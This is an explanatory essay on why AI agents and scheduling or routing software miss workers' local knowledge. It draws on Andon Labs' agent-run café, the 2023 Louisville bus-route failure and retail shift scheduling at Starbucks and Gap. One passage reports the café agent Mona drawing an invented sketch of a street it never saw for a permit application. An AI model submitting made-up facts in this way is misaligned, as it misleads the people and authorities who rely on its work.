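# AI agents in charge of operations whose local knowledge they cannot see

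## What local knowledge is and why a managing system misses it

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, payments and ordering systems. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents by having them run real businesses, opened a café in Stockholm with an agent named Mona as its manager. According to the company, Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week of stocking up, although the café has no stove, and the staff had to tell Mona that they could not cook them. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the company's account in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

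The staff had local knowledge that Mona lacked. Local knowledge is knowledge of the particular circumstances of a place and time, held by the people who are there. This gap is older than AI agents. Companies have long practised algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, schedule, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), describes how such systems in ride-hailing and logistics allocate and sequence tasks, set performance measures and enforce norms of behaviour. A routing program of this sort does one job and has no part in deciding what the depot buys or whom it hires.

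Some agents now hold all of these powers together. Mona received a budget of about $21,000 and the authority to hire staff and order goods, and it arranged the electricity, permits and wholesale accounts (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, got $100,000 and a company card. It picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the workers (The Next Web, 2026, *The AI store manager fired its first human*). But Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers, on guaranteed pay (Fortune, 2026), and when Luna recommended a dismissal in August 2026, people at the lab reviewed the decision before carrying it out. These are experiments, and so far they are poor businesses. In November, Mona's café was logging fewer than ten purchases on most days (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running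 a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). Ordinary employers mostly give software narrower powers over far more people.

### Why the knowledge stays local

The classic account of the problem comes from a debate about socialism in the 1930s and 1940s, when economists disputed whether a central board could plan a whole economy. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no board ever has all the relevant facts, and that if one did, the rest would be a matter of pure logic. The facts exist only in scattered, often contradictory pieces, each known to different people. Many concern what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine that stands idle half the day or a surplus that could cover an interruption in supply. One of his examples is the shipper who makes a living by filling cargo steamers that would otherwise sail half empty.

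Hayek gave two reasons why reporting local knowledge to the centre is not enough. Statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and a decision may depend on those details. The facts also change from day to day. He argued that totals look steady largely because people on the ground keep adjusting, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. He concluded that decisions which depend on such facts must be left to the "man on the spot", or at least made with that person's active cooperation.

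Hayek thought the man on the spot needs to know how his choice fits with what everyone else is doing, as well as the local facts. In a market, he can learn this from prices. A manufacturer who uses tin need not know why tin has become scarce, only that it now costs more. Inside a company there is often no such price. A driver who leaves the planned route for a better street gets no signal about the delay this causes three stops later, while the planning software may have that information. Hayek's argument can therefore favour the system as well as the worker, and it does not justify overrides (changes people make to a system's decisions or recommendations) in general.

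In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott examined what happens when the centre acts on its simplified picture. He restated his argument in "The Trouble with the View from Above", the lead essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. His model case is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials who wanted to forecast revenue sorted trees into five size classes and calculated the timber each would yield. Their tables left out the fodder, thatch, kindling and medicinal roots that villagers took from the same woods. Foresters then replanted the woods to match the tables, with a single species of a single age in straight rows. For nearly a century the new forests gave steady yields at low cost, so for decades anyone who checked the plan against its own figures would have judged it a success. Then the soil that the old forest had built up ran out, and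 growth fell steeply.

Scott calls the practical skill that such plans leave out *metis*. The essay *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) quotes his defence of "the indispensable role of practical knowledge, informal processes, and improvisation". Scott also saw the value of standard records. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, which suits both towns. But several other nearby towns have a Durham Road, so someone injured in a crash needs to be able to tell the ambulance dispatcher "Route 77". Scott adds that large companies simplify as drastically as states do, but only when it is profitable.

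Hayek and Scott were both writing about tables and maps, but a language model can read ordinary sentences. Mona could have learned about the stove from one short message. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI can turn so much local knowledge into transferable data that control will tend to move to headquarters. How far this can go depends on how much of what workers know can be put into words.

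### What people know and cannot say

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that people use a great deal of knowledge that they have not put into words, and sometimes cannot. He called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". The standard example is riding a bicycle. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) explains that to stay upright, a rider who tips by an angle *a* at speed *v* must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*a*. This rule doesn't help a learner, and people who ride well have never heard of it. In his view, explicit instructions also rest on tacit knowledge, because someone has to understand and apply them, so a person who has memorised a driving manual still has to learn to drive.

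Polanyi also drew on an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables came up, but could not identify them when questioned. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding for years and accepted it in 1960. A stockroom worker with a bad feeling about an order may likewise be right for reasons that no questioning will bring out, or the feeling may be worthless. A manager who hears only the hunch can't tell which, whereas the psychologists could check because they knew which syllables came with shocks.

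The sociologist Harry Collins objected that Polanyi's term covers too much. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) traces much of the confusion in the field to switching between the everyday meaning of "tacit", what *is not* said, and Polanyi's meaning, what *cannot* be said. He sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps it from being stated. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of how people happen to relate to one another, and someone could state it with enough effort. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, as balance does. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. For example, following the rule "do not walk too close to others in the street" requires knowing what counts as too close, which changes with the circumstances, and no list of further rules would be complete.

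The missing stove is the simplest kind of relational knowledge. It takes five words to say, but people who work in a kitchen seldom think to say it. Some skills that look bodily can also be made explicit. The management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi described how designers worked out what bakers do when they knead dough and built it into a bread-making machine. They treated this as the pattern for tacit knowledge in general, but Collins replies that it fits only the relational kind. In 2010, he expected machines to lack collective knowledge until somebody found a way to socialise them. Language models have since learned many general social conventions from text, but the conventions of a particular workplace are harder to learn because hardly anyone writes them down.

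### Four kinds of missing knowledge

For a system that manages a workplace from a distance, it helps to sort the gaps by what it would take to fill them.

Some facts have never been recorded. The stove is one example. Most absences also go unrecorded, because people rarely list what a kitchen lacks.

Other facts are recorded, but the record is wrong or out of date. Suppose the stock file shows twelve litres of milk, but this morning a barista poured four of them down the sink because the fridge had failed overnight. This is worse than a blank field, which would at least give the agent some reason to ask, because the wrong number looks just like a right one. Written procedures can have the same problem. Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) warn in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* that what a company has put on paper can differ vastly from what its people do.

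Local knowledge also includes skills that are hard to describe. In Polanyi's example, medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and their teachers cannot convey the ability in words. An experienced baker's sense of when dough is ready is similar. A sensor might capture part of it, but a questionnaire would capture little.

The last kind is local norms and relationships. The coffee news site Sprudge, citing the Associated Press, noted that Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which breaks with workplace custom. Someone could have typed that norm into a message in a few seconds, but it is much harder to write down which supplier will do a favour at short notice and how often one can ask before the goodwill runs out.

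### Confident and wrong

A little notation makes it possible to compare cases from different trades. Let X be everything the system has to go on when it decides, such as sales figures, the menu and messages from staff. Let U be private information: whatever bears on the outcome and is available to the worker but not to the system. Let Y be the outcome, in this case whether the café uses the eggs. The best forecast that anyone can make from X alone is an average over the possible values of U:

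P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, U = u) × P(U = u | X), summed over every value u.

Imagine a hundred cafés that look identical in the records. Ninety-five have a stove and use their eggs, while the other five have no stove and throw them away. A system that has only the records should put the chance that a café will use its eggs at 95%, and over the hundred cafés it will be right 95 times. It is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. But in each of the five cafés without a stove the chance is zero, and everyone who works there knows it. Calibration doesn't reveal this because it is measured across many cases together.

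Current models also tend to be overconfident even when they have their facts wrong, as Tomašev and colleagues point out. Engineers can work on this by comparing stated confidence with results. Even if they succeeded, a rule that hands decisions to a person whenever confidence drops below 90% would still let all five cafés' egg orders through. A more capable model does not solve the problem by thinking harder about X, but it may find traces of U in X that a weaker model would overlook, perhaps in a photograph of the kitchen or a suspiciously small electricity bill.

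Private information U matters only where it changes the forecast, meaning that P(Y | X, U) differs from P(Y | X). Knowing about the stove changes the forecast for eggs but not for napkins. People can also misuse what they know. A driver who knows that a street floods may still overestimate the delay, and overriding the system then does more harm than the flood would have done.

Agents also fail in ways that have nothing to do with U. A member of Andon Labs' staff told the Associated Press that Mona lost track of its past orders once they dropped out of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at one time. This was forgetting, because the information had been in X and better memory would restore it. When Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, it had the information about the sandwiches but reasoned badly. Agents can also invent facts to fill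 gaps in their local knowledge. Mona had never seen the street outside the café, yet it drew a sketch of it for an outdoor seating permit, and the police sent the application back. An outsider who sees only the order or the form often can't tell which failure produced it. If Mona's files had included a list of kitchen equipment, the mistake with the eggs would have been forgetting or carelessness instead of ignorance.

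### Detecting, asking, deferring, escalating

Several steps lie between missing a fact and acting well without it, and a system can manage one and fail at the next. Detecting means establishing that something outside X may bear on the decision, for instance by noticing that no file mentions how the kitchen cooks. Asking means requesting the fact from someone, such as whether there is a stove, while keeping the decision. Deferring means leaving the decision to a person, such as letting a barista write the egg order. Escalating means passing the problem to someone with the knowledge or authority to settle it. Either the system or a person can escalate, as when a barista calls Andon Labs about the orders.

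Whether asking or deferring works better depends on the kind of knowledge. Asking moves a piece of U into X, and it works well for facts that people can easily state, such as those about stoves and spilt milk. It works badly for the baker's dough because the baker can judge the dough but can give few reasons for the judgment. Deferring to the baker uses more of what the baker knows.

A system first has to detect that it lacks local knowledge. Marx and colleagues propose that a system should compare each problem with the knowledge it has, and when it finds a "grounding gap", reduce its own authority and request specific human input. Their example is a paint inspection system that meets an unfamiliar car part. The proposal comes from a position paper and has not been tested in a trial. The example is also an easy case, because a new part is visible in the camera image, whereas a café's order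 history would not look unusual if the café had no stove.

When the system misses a problem, the workers have to point it out, and they may keep quiet. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation for a difference in rank or experience so large that it impedes communication. Junior people stop voicing doubts, and senior people give vague instructions because they overestimate what the juniors know. Workers at the San Francisco shop can contradict Luna without risking their pay as long as Andon Labs guarantees it. A delivery driver whose routes and ratings come from the same software may have more to lose by speaking up.

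## School bus routes in Louisville, 2023

In the summer of 2023, the school district in Louisville, Kentucky, gave its bus drivers routes that a computer program had designed. The drivers told officials that the routes were too long and too hard, but the district used them anyway. On the first day of school, 9 August, some children waited for buses that never came, and the last child got home at about 10 p.m. The district then closed its schools for more than a week.

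The program belonged to AlphaRoute, a Massachusetts company that advertises machine learning, but it was not an AI agent. A district spokesman told Government Technology that, according to the company, AI had no part in these routes (*Software Linked to Bus Route Disaster at Louisville Schools*). They came from mathematical optimisation, an older technique common in transport and delivery.

### Too few drivers

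Jefferson County Public Schools, the district that covers Louisville, has about 96,000 students. It had fewer than 600 bus drivers in August 2023, down from more than 900 a few years earlier, according to Louisville Public Media's *JCPS officials working to fix bus fiasco as students return to school*. In June 2021 the district signed a no-bid contract with AlphaRoute for new school start times and for bus routes that would need fewer drivers. *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities* (March 2024), a 248-page audit by Prismatic Services, a consulting firm hired by the school board, gives the fullest account of what followed and puts the district's total spending on AlphaRoute at $858,167.

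In June 2022 the school board approved a plan that let families in western Louisville choose a school close to home, while children already enrolled elsewhere could stay. For several years the buses would have to serve both the old boundaries and the new ones. Staff estimated that this would take 100 to 125 extra routes. The district ended the next school year with 731 routes. In November 2022 staff also expected to have only about 550 drivers by August 2023. Prismatic Services found no sign that anyone gave the board these estimates.

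The district had fewer drivers to cover its routes, so each bus had to make more trips. It replaced the two old start times, 7:40 and 9:05, with nine new ones so that a bus could take children to one school and then go out again for the next. Most schools started at 7:40, 8:40 or 9:40 (WDRB, a local television station, reported both timetables). The district had planned to try new start times at a few schools in August 2022, but it dropped the trial and changed the start times, routes and school choice rules together a year later.

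### How a bus-routing optimiser works

An optimiser is a program that searches a very large number of possible plans for one that scores well on a stated measure, called the objective. For school buses, the inputs are the students' addresses and schools, the places where a bus may stop, the driving times between them, the schools' start times (bell times) and the number of buses. The program assigns students to stops and joins the stops into runs that each end at a school. It then links runs so that one bus can do several in a morning. The objective is usually to use as few buses as possible. Plans must also stay within limits, called constraints, on seats, walking distance and time on the bus. AlphaRoute could also propose new bell times, which allowed more ways to link runs.

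Everything depends on how long a run takes. A simple estimate is:

T = D + a × (number of stops) + b × (number of students)

Here D is the driving time, *a* is the time lost at each stop and *b* is the time each student takes to board. A bus can do a second run only if it can finish the first, unload and reach the next starting point in time. Smaller values of *a* and *b* shorten the planned runs, even though children board no faster, so more runs can be linked and the plan needs fewer buses.

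AlphaRoute asked the district for these values in a spreadsheet, and the district answered "60?" seconds per stop, "10?" seconds per student and "15-20?" minutes for how early a bus should reach school. Prismatic Services took the question marks to mean that whoever filled in the form did not know the figures the district was using. In notes beside the answers, AlphaRoute changed them to 30 seconds, 5 seconds and 5 minutes. The company told WHAS11, another local station, that it made these changes at the district's direction. The question marks showed that the figures needed checking, but the program needs plain numbers, and once someone entered those, the doubt was no longer visible. Timing stops on a bus for a few mornings would have produced a better figure.

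Suppose the district's guesses were right and the plan used AlphaRoute's figures. For a hypothetical bus with three linked runs, each with 12 stops and 40 students, and no spare time between them, every run would take 12 × 30 + 40 × 5 = 560 seconds longer than planned. That is 9 minutes 20 seconds per run, or less than a minute per stop.

| Run | School starts | Planned arrival | Actual arrival | Minutes late for school |
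|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7:40 | 7:35 | 7:44 | 4 |
| 2 | 8:40 | 8:35 | 8:54 | 14 |
| 3 | 9:40 | 9:35 | 10:03 | 23 |

If staff then add one stop to each run, which takes two more minutes, and don't change the timetable, the third group of children arrives 29 minutes late. This happened on a large scale in Louisville. The superintendent, Marty Pollio, said that staff had added thousands of stops without adding the time drivers would need (Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner, 2023, *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids*).

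Spare time between runs limits the damage. If each run takes *e* minutes longer than planned and the bus has *s* spare minutes before the next one, the delay after run *k* is:

delay(k) = max(0, delay(k − 1) − s) + e

With ten spare minutes, the imaginary bus would start every run on time and reach each school about four minutes late. But spare minutes use up bus time, so a program whose objective is to use few buses will remove them unless a constraint prevents this. Pollio said the old schedule had some room for error and the new one had none.

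The location data from 9 August fit this pattern. Of the recorded arrivals, 45% were late at schools starting at 7:40, 74% at those starting at 8:40 and more than 80% at those starting at 9:40. Some may have been wrongly recorded as late, because the district had not set up the tracking zones properly. Drivers had been used to two runs in the morning and two in the afternoon. By January 2024, most buses had three in the morning, and more than half had four or five in the afternoon.

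The choice of objective mattered too. The district had asked for greater efficiency that would also make buses less crowded and rides shorter. AlphaRoute's reply began with reducing the number of buses and did not mention crowding or ride times. In December 2023 the buses drove 45% more miles than in December 2022. According to Prismatic Services, this was mainly because, under the plan, far fewer children changed buses at shared depots and most afternoon runs no longer retraced the morning ones.

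### The warnings in July

The district's transportation department had little part in the planning. Its director asked to join and was refused. Some staff told the auditors that he was fairly new and had other problems to deal with, or that the department's specialists lacked experience or would not be objective. A manager from the mapping office, who had once worked in transportation, stood in for the department. In January 2023 AlphaRoute sent the district a list of start times and charts for a plan with about 570 buses. These did not show how long each bus would be out or how many children would have longer rides. The board approved the start times in March.

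AlphaRoute and the auditors disagree about when the routes arrived. According to Prismatic Services, the district received a first version on 10 July and the final one on 17 July, although its usual deadline for finished routes was 1 July. AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media that the company had delivered a complete plan in May, and that the district then asked for another one with new student data. Emails show that the district sent data files on 13 June and that the new plan was ready on 7 July. Prismatic's founder, Tatia Prieto, replied in Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* that the May files were incomplete and meant only for checking stop locations. On either account, the district received the routes it would use between three and five weeks before school opened.

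The transportation coordinators, who normally drew up the routes themselves, worked 35 days in a row trying to fix them. Some stops required children to cross a multilane road with no crosswalk. Some directions required a bus to turn around in the middle of a street or go down a road it would have to back out of. A driver's route sheet had grown from about 12 pages to more than 30, yet it left out directions from the bus compound to the first stop.

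John Stovall, the president of the drivers' union, said that drivers had warned officials before school began and that the biggest problem was too little time between stops. Prismatic Services found that the district's leaders had heard concerns from transportation staff, school principals and a union representative. Of 101 principals who had concerns about the routes, 94 told someone. When one school pointed out that some of its buses would arrive more than an hour after dismissal, the central office in effect told it to wait and see what happened on the first day. Several days before opening, leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they could expect buses to run 20 to 30 minutes late, but they kept staffing on the phone line for parents at its usual level.

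A week after the first day of classes, Pollio told the school board that "we should have taken the bus driver feedback". Younger students returned to school on 18 August and high school students on 21 August. Federal investigators later found striking racial inequities in the delays, according to Louisville Public Media's *DOJ says JCPS bus delays led to major racial disparities, records show* (2024).

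### What the audit found, and the replies

AlphaRoute blamed much of the trouble on about 5,000 stops that the district had added since July, raising the total by 15%, from 33,363 to 38,389. Prismatic Services answered that many of the additions fixed omissions in the plan. It said AlphaRoute had left out most of the stops for two schools and all the stops for about 1,500 children who had stayed at their old schools. Hanlon called the finding about the two schools "100% untrue" and said that fewer than 100 students lacked a morning or afternoon stop.

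The auditors' estimates of the necessary repairs add up to 5,018 stops, almost exactly the whole increase. But the largest estimate, 3,000 stops for the 1,500 children, may be too high, because it gives every child a separate new stop in each direction and children often share stops. Neither the company nor the district could fully explain why staff had added the stops.

Hanlon also accused Prismatic of a conflict of interest because it advises school districts on bus routes and start times. Prieto replied that her firm sells neither algorithms nor routing software. The accusation still has some merit, since several board members wanted to hire Prismatic to help with the next year's routes. The district accepted all but one of the recommendations but objected to how Prieto presented them, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation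 audit*. Its chief operations officer called her statement that the district was only 17 drivers short "patently false".

Four causes remain after these disputes, and only one of them is a lack of local knowledge. That lack explains the dangerous stops, the impossible turns and probably some of the bad timings. It may also have made the driver shortage look worse than it was. The district planned seats for all 62,000-plus eligible children, while state figures suggest that about 50,000 rode each day. The coordinators probably had rider counts for their own buses, or could have got them from drivers. Districts with good counts assign more children to a bus than it has seats, because some never turn up. AlphaRoute asked for ridership data only in June 2023, after the board had approved the start times, and apparently got a list of everyone eligible instead.

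Because the routes arrived late, staff lost the weeks in which they would normally have fixed such errors. The district was also short of drivers. The plan needed 567 buses, and with fewer than 600 drivers, the district had at most about 30 people to cover absences. The remaining cause was poor management. Prismatic Services found no proper project plan and no fallback in case the routes came late, and the agreement with AlphaRoute set no delivery date.

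### Could listening to the drivers have prevented it?

Whether the drivers' warnings could have helped depends on when the district listened. Drivers did not see their routes until a few weeks before school opened, and Prismatic Services estimates that rerouting a large district can take a year or more. By then it was too late to produce good routes, but the district could have delayed the opening, which would have helped. While the schools were closed, drivers spent several days practising, and more than 200 other employees volunteered to ride along, some of them to give directions by GPS. Soon after the schools reopened, the last student was getting home at about 7 p.m. The district could have arranged the practice and the ride-alongs before the schools first opened on 9 August.

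Local knowledge would not have been enough to make the plan work. In a survey that ran from December 2023 to early January, 66% of principals said transportation was much worse than the year before. In January, after drivers had been on the routes for months, auditors watched morning arrivals at 12 schools, and at least one bus came late at 10 of them.

Consulting a few experienced drivers in 2021 might have helped more, because they could have corrected the guesses in the spreadsheet. Coordinators who saw the finished plan noticed that some neighbouring schools had the same start time and would hold up each other's traffic, a mistake that would have been easy to fix before the board voted. But accurate timings would also have made the runs longer, which would have required more buses. The district would then have learned, well before any child was waiting at a stop, that it could not keep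 all its promises with the staff it had.

The officials who doubted the drivers' objectivity had a point, though a weak one. Longer routes mean longer days, so "too far and too hard" could describe a route that drivers disliked or one that nobody could finish on time. A timed test drive would have shown which it was. The drivers also saw only part of the problem. Stovall admitted that nobody had expected it to be so bad, and a driver who knows one route cannot add up the delays across hundreds. The central office could, and its list of 70 schools shows that it did. By August the knowledge was no longer only local. Drivers and coordinators had escalated the problem but had no power to halt the launch, and those with that power let it go ahead.

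The older, hand-made routes had problems too. In the same survey, 77% of principals said that some buses were typically not in line at dismissal in 2022–23.

### Columbus, Cincinnati and Boston

The district could have learned about the risk from two nearby cities, but it never checked AlphaRoute's references, according to the auditors. Columbus, Ohio, began using the company's routes in the autumn of 2022 under a three-year contract worth $1.6 million. Its staff could not make changes quickly enough in the company's software and went back to their old program in the middle of the school year. Cincinnati hired the company in April 2022 for $150,000 and was not satisfied with the results. Its school district told Loller and colleagues that staff had to redo the routes and "physically evaluate each stop".

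AlphaRoute grew out of a project between the Boston schools and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and there the routes did better. News reports credited them with cutting 50 buses and saving $5 million. Transportation officials had checked and adjusted the routes before using them, so Boston combined the program's search with its staff's knowledge of the streets. (Software can also try to learn such knowledge from the routes that drivers have actually driven, as Amazon's has.)

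The researchers also proposed new start times for Boston's schools. The city announced a plan in December 2017 and withdrew it within weeks, after parents protested. In a 2019 paper, the researchers argued that an algorithm would let leaders decide by "an objective standard agreed on by the community". The protests suggest that many parents had not agreed to the standard. But the parents saw the new times months before they would have taken effect, while Louisville's drivers got their routes only weeks ahead.

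### What Louisville did next

In April 2024 the board voted to cut bus service for magnet schools, which draw students from across the district. The auditors had warned that this would be unfair. The district also set up its own six-person routing team. The team went back to giving drivers the same area in the morning and afternoon, and planned a longer summer practice period. Schools could no longer add stops on their own.

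Christine Turner, a driver, told WDRB in 2025, "We designed our own routes, basically." She called that school year a dream compared with the one before. Her account supports the case for using drivers' knowledge, but the buses were also carrying fewer children after the cuts, and nobody has measured how much each change helped.

In 2025 the district bought new routing software, Traversa, for $1,193,681, and planned to use it districtwide starting in the 2026–27 school year. A spokeswoman said the district's routing staff would keep control of the final decisions. Turner thought the money was badly spent and wanted routing left to the drivers.

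People who make the final decision can still miss a local fact. In August 2026 the district moved a sixth-grader's stop from her family's driveway to an unsafe road, and later blamed a mapping error. According to Schanie's *JCPS blames mapping error for moving 6th grader's bus stop*, the district moved the stop back less than 24 hours after a television report on the family's concerns.

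## Automated shift scheduling in shops

Many retail chains schedule shifts with software similar to the program that planned Louisville's buses. It tries to cover a store's expected workload with a limited number of paid hours, within rules about when each person can work. It runs every week, so one mistake does less harm than a mistake in a school district's yearly routes, and a store manager can usually correct the schedule before the staff get it.

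### From last year's sales to this week's shifts

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how retail chains usually schedule shifts. To plan week 20, for example, a chain's finance department takes the store's sales or customer traffic from week 20 of the previous year and adjusts for business trends and the weather. Headquarters then converts the expected sales into hours of labour. Finally, software assigns the hours, first to full-time staff and then to part-timers at times they have said they are available.

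In simplified form, the conversion into hours is:

H = (S × g) / p + F

Here *S* is last year's sales, *g* is the adjustment for growth, *p* is the sales that one hour of labour should bring in, and *F* is the time for fixed jobs such as unpacking deliveries. Suppose a shop sold $40,000 last year, headquarters expects 5% growth, each hour of labour should bring in $120, and the fixed jobs take 50 hours. The shop gets 42,000 / 120 + 50 = 400 hours. The program then works out how many people the shop needs in each half-hour of the week. It looks for a set of shifts that meets those numbers without exceeding 400 hours or scheduling anyone outside their stated availability.

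Local facts can get lost at every step. If roadworks closed the street in week 20 last year, that week's poor sales feed into this year's forecast unless someone corrects them. Workday, which sells scheduling software, tells customers to enter holidays and events so that its model can account for them (*Set Up Labor Demand Forecasting*). Its program also fills gaps in the sales history with zeros and replaces outliers, according to Workday's *Labor Optimization Machine Learning Process* (2026). The program could then treat a morning when the till was offline as one without customers, and discard a real rush during a street fair as an error.

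Fixed jobs can be scheduled at the wrong time even when the plan allows the right number of hours for them. If the plan has two people unloading a delivery at six and the lorry always comes at nine, they wait for three hours and then unload while customers need help. At the last step, a simple program checks only how many people are scheduled. If the shop needs one person at opening time, a new hire who cannot open alone meets the requirement.

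A parent who looks after a child until nine can enter those hours as unavailable. Managers at the clothing chain Gap felt they were scrupulous about respecting such limits. But staff who could rule out certain hours often had no control over when they did work. A yes-or-no form also cannot record a conditional answer such as "eight is fine if my sister is in town".

Newer products accept more of this information. A Workday datasheet lists assignment by skills and preferences as well as availability. Workforce.com sells a scheduling agent that takes typed instructions and publishes nothing until a manager approves it, according to the company's page *AI Scheduling Agent*. A manager could type that Sam can't open alone, but somebody has to think of that first, as with the missing stove in Stockholm.

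### Starbucks in 2014

In August 2014 Jodi Kantor reported in the *New York Times* on Jannette Navarro, a Starbucks barista and single mother in San Diego whose shifts came from automated scheduling software. Navarro rarely learned her hours more than three days before the working week began, and she had to arrange childcare around them. Kantor also described "clopening", when the same person closes a shop late at night and opens it a few hours later.

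Starbucks almost immediately told its 130,000 baristas that it would curb clopening, post all hours at least a week ahead and revise the software to allow more input from managers. A year later, Noam Scheiber interviewed five current or recent workers for the same newspaper. Most said they still often got their schedules a week or less in advance, and two said their stores still practised clopening. The Center for Popular Democracy, an advocacy group, collected similar complaints from about 200 people who identified themselves as baristas. These accounts can't establish how common the problem was, but together they make it unlikely that the announcement had ended it. Giving managers more input would have done little for Navarro unless they used it early enough for her to find a babysitter.

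### The experiment at Gap

Gap let researchers test whether steadier schedules would cost it money. After a 2015 trial in three San Francisco Bay Area stores, the company required managers throughout the United States to publish schedules two weeks ahead and banned on-call shifts, which a store could cancel a few hours before they started.

The main experiment ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of them and kept the three trial stores in the treatment group, for a total of 19 treated stores and nine controls. The new national rules applied to both groups, so the experiment measured the effect of five further practices.

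Managers in the treated stores set standard start and end times and tried to give people the same shifts from week to week. They also offered a core group of part-timers a loose guarantee of at least 20 hours. Staff could swap shifts through a phone app without involving a manager. In 13 of the treated stores, Gap paid for one or two extra people during a four-hour window each day, at times when the researchers expected more staff to raise sales.

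Gap's scheduling software kept running as before, and managers who followed the new practices usually overrode part or all of its output. Many had already been changing its schedules because it did not account for workers' skills. "I wish PM would remember who I'm plugging in where", said one manager, referring to the program by its initials. The software also made it difficult to copy a good schedule from one week to the next.

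Schedules became only slightly steadier:

| Measure | With the new practices | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a shift was scheduled for the same time of day (best quarter) | 66% | 62% |
| Shifts that began or ended at least 15 minutes off schedule | 41% | 46% |
| Part-timers who could easily anticipate their weekly hours (survey) | 71% | 63% |
| Staff with at least some say in how many hours they worked (survey) | 53% | 42% |

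The average worker did not get more hours, although about half of the part-timers wanted them. Even so, Williams and colleagues estimated that the practices raised median sales by 7% and sales per hour of labour by 5%. They estimated the extra revenue (not profit) at $2.9 million over 35 weeks and the cost of additional staff at about $31,200, excluding the time managers spent on the changes.

A later analysis in *Management Science* found a smaller gain in sales. Sales rose by 3.3% and labour use fell by 1.8%, raising productivity by 5.1%, according to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*. The two analyses found similar productivity gains, and 3.3% is the safer figure for sales. The later analysis attributes the productivity gain to greater effort and less lateness. The original report attributed it to experienced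 staff, who were less likely to leave treated stores, though overall turnover did not change. Workers' sleep quality also improved by 6% to 8%, according to the Aspen Institute.

The experiment does not isolate the value of what managers knew, because the five practices came as a package and most treated stores also got extra staff. Managers had volunteered, and those in treated stores knew which group they were in. Gap and Equitable Growth helped fund the study. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the software's schedules were not the best available, since managers changed them heavily and the stores did better.

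The steadier schedules also saved managers work. A manager in a medium-sized store said that writing the schedule now took an hour and a half, down from three to four hours. In a large store, the time fell from three days to four hours. Managers at Gap saved this time by overriding the program once and then reusing the result, whereas vendors had promised that automation would save it.

### Changes that came from headquarters

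At Gap, changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the week-to-week variation in payroll hours, though retailers often blame unstable shifts on unpredictable customers. In interviews every two weeks, store managers blamed headquarters for much of the remaining variation.

Deliveries were one cause. One manager expected 250 boxes and got 11, and others learned how much was coming only two days ahead, long after they had published the schedule. Promotions were another cause. When headquarters changed a discount or moved a sale, staff had to reprint signs and rearrange tables before opening, and the store got no extra payroll for it. One store had four such changes in a week. Visits by company leaders also took up hours. One manager with four days' notice of a visit added 100 to 150 hours of work, and another spent 70 hours preparing for a visit that never took place.

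In these cases, headquarters had the missing information or could have had it. Marketing staff knew that the date of a sale was changing, but the people making the schedule found out too late. A store manager could not have predicted the change from local knowledge. A scheduling program with access to the marketing calendar might have done better than the manager, if marketing kept to the calendar.

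Sick staff, students' exams and managers' own choices also change a store's hours, so the 30% figure does not show that headquarters was responsible for the other 70%. Headquarters was convinced that most of the instability came from the stores. The study describes the store managers' side in much more detail because its regular interviews were with them.

Headquarters also limited how far managers could go in correcting a schedule, even if they knew what was wrong with it. When a Gap store exceeded its allotted hours, an email to the whole district highlighted its name in red. Managers in Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules* complained that payroll budgets sometimes arrived late and that nobody had set aside time for them to write schedules.

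### When managers override the schedule

Managers often override automated schedules. Williams and colleagues cite earlier research at another retailer where managers edited 70% of schedules. Caleb Kwon, Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo studied whether companies should let managers override an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules labour. They used five years of records from a grocery chain with more than 500 stores, according to Harvard Business School's *Publications*. *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (Kwon, 2024) describes the work as showing how managers can raise a store's labour productivity by overriding the tool.

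That claim is about what overrides can achieve, and many could still do harm. Such records are also harder to interpret than an experiment because managers choose when to intervene. If they add staff before a local festival, sales will rise partly because of the festival. However, Kwon identifies a problem that a tool matching staff to forecast demand could miss. Inconsistent schedules can make people late or absent more often, so a plan that fits the forecast may leave the shop short of staff on the day.

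A manager who overrides a staffing system may have information about the team that the system lacks, or may want to keep good workers whom another area needs more. In 2026 BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, drawing on reporting by Business Insider, described warehouse managers who repeatedly overrode an AI staffing system. They distrusted it most when its recommendations seemed to threaten the performance of their own areas.

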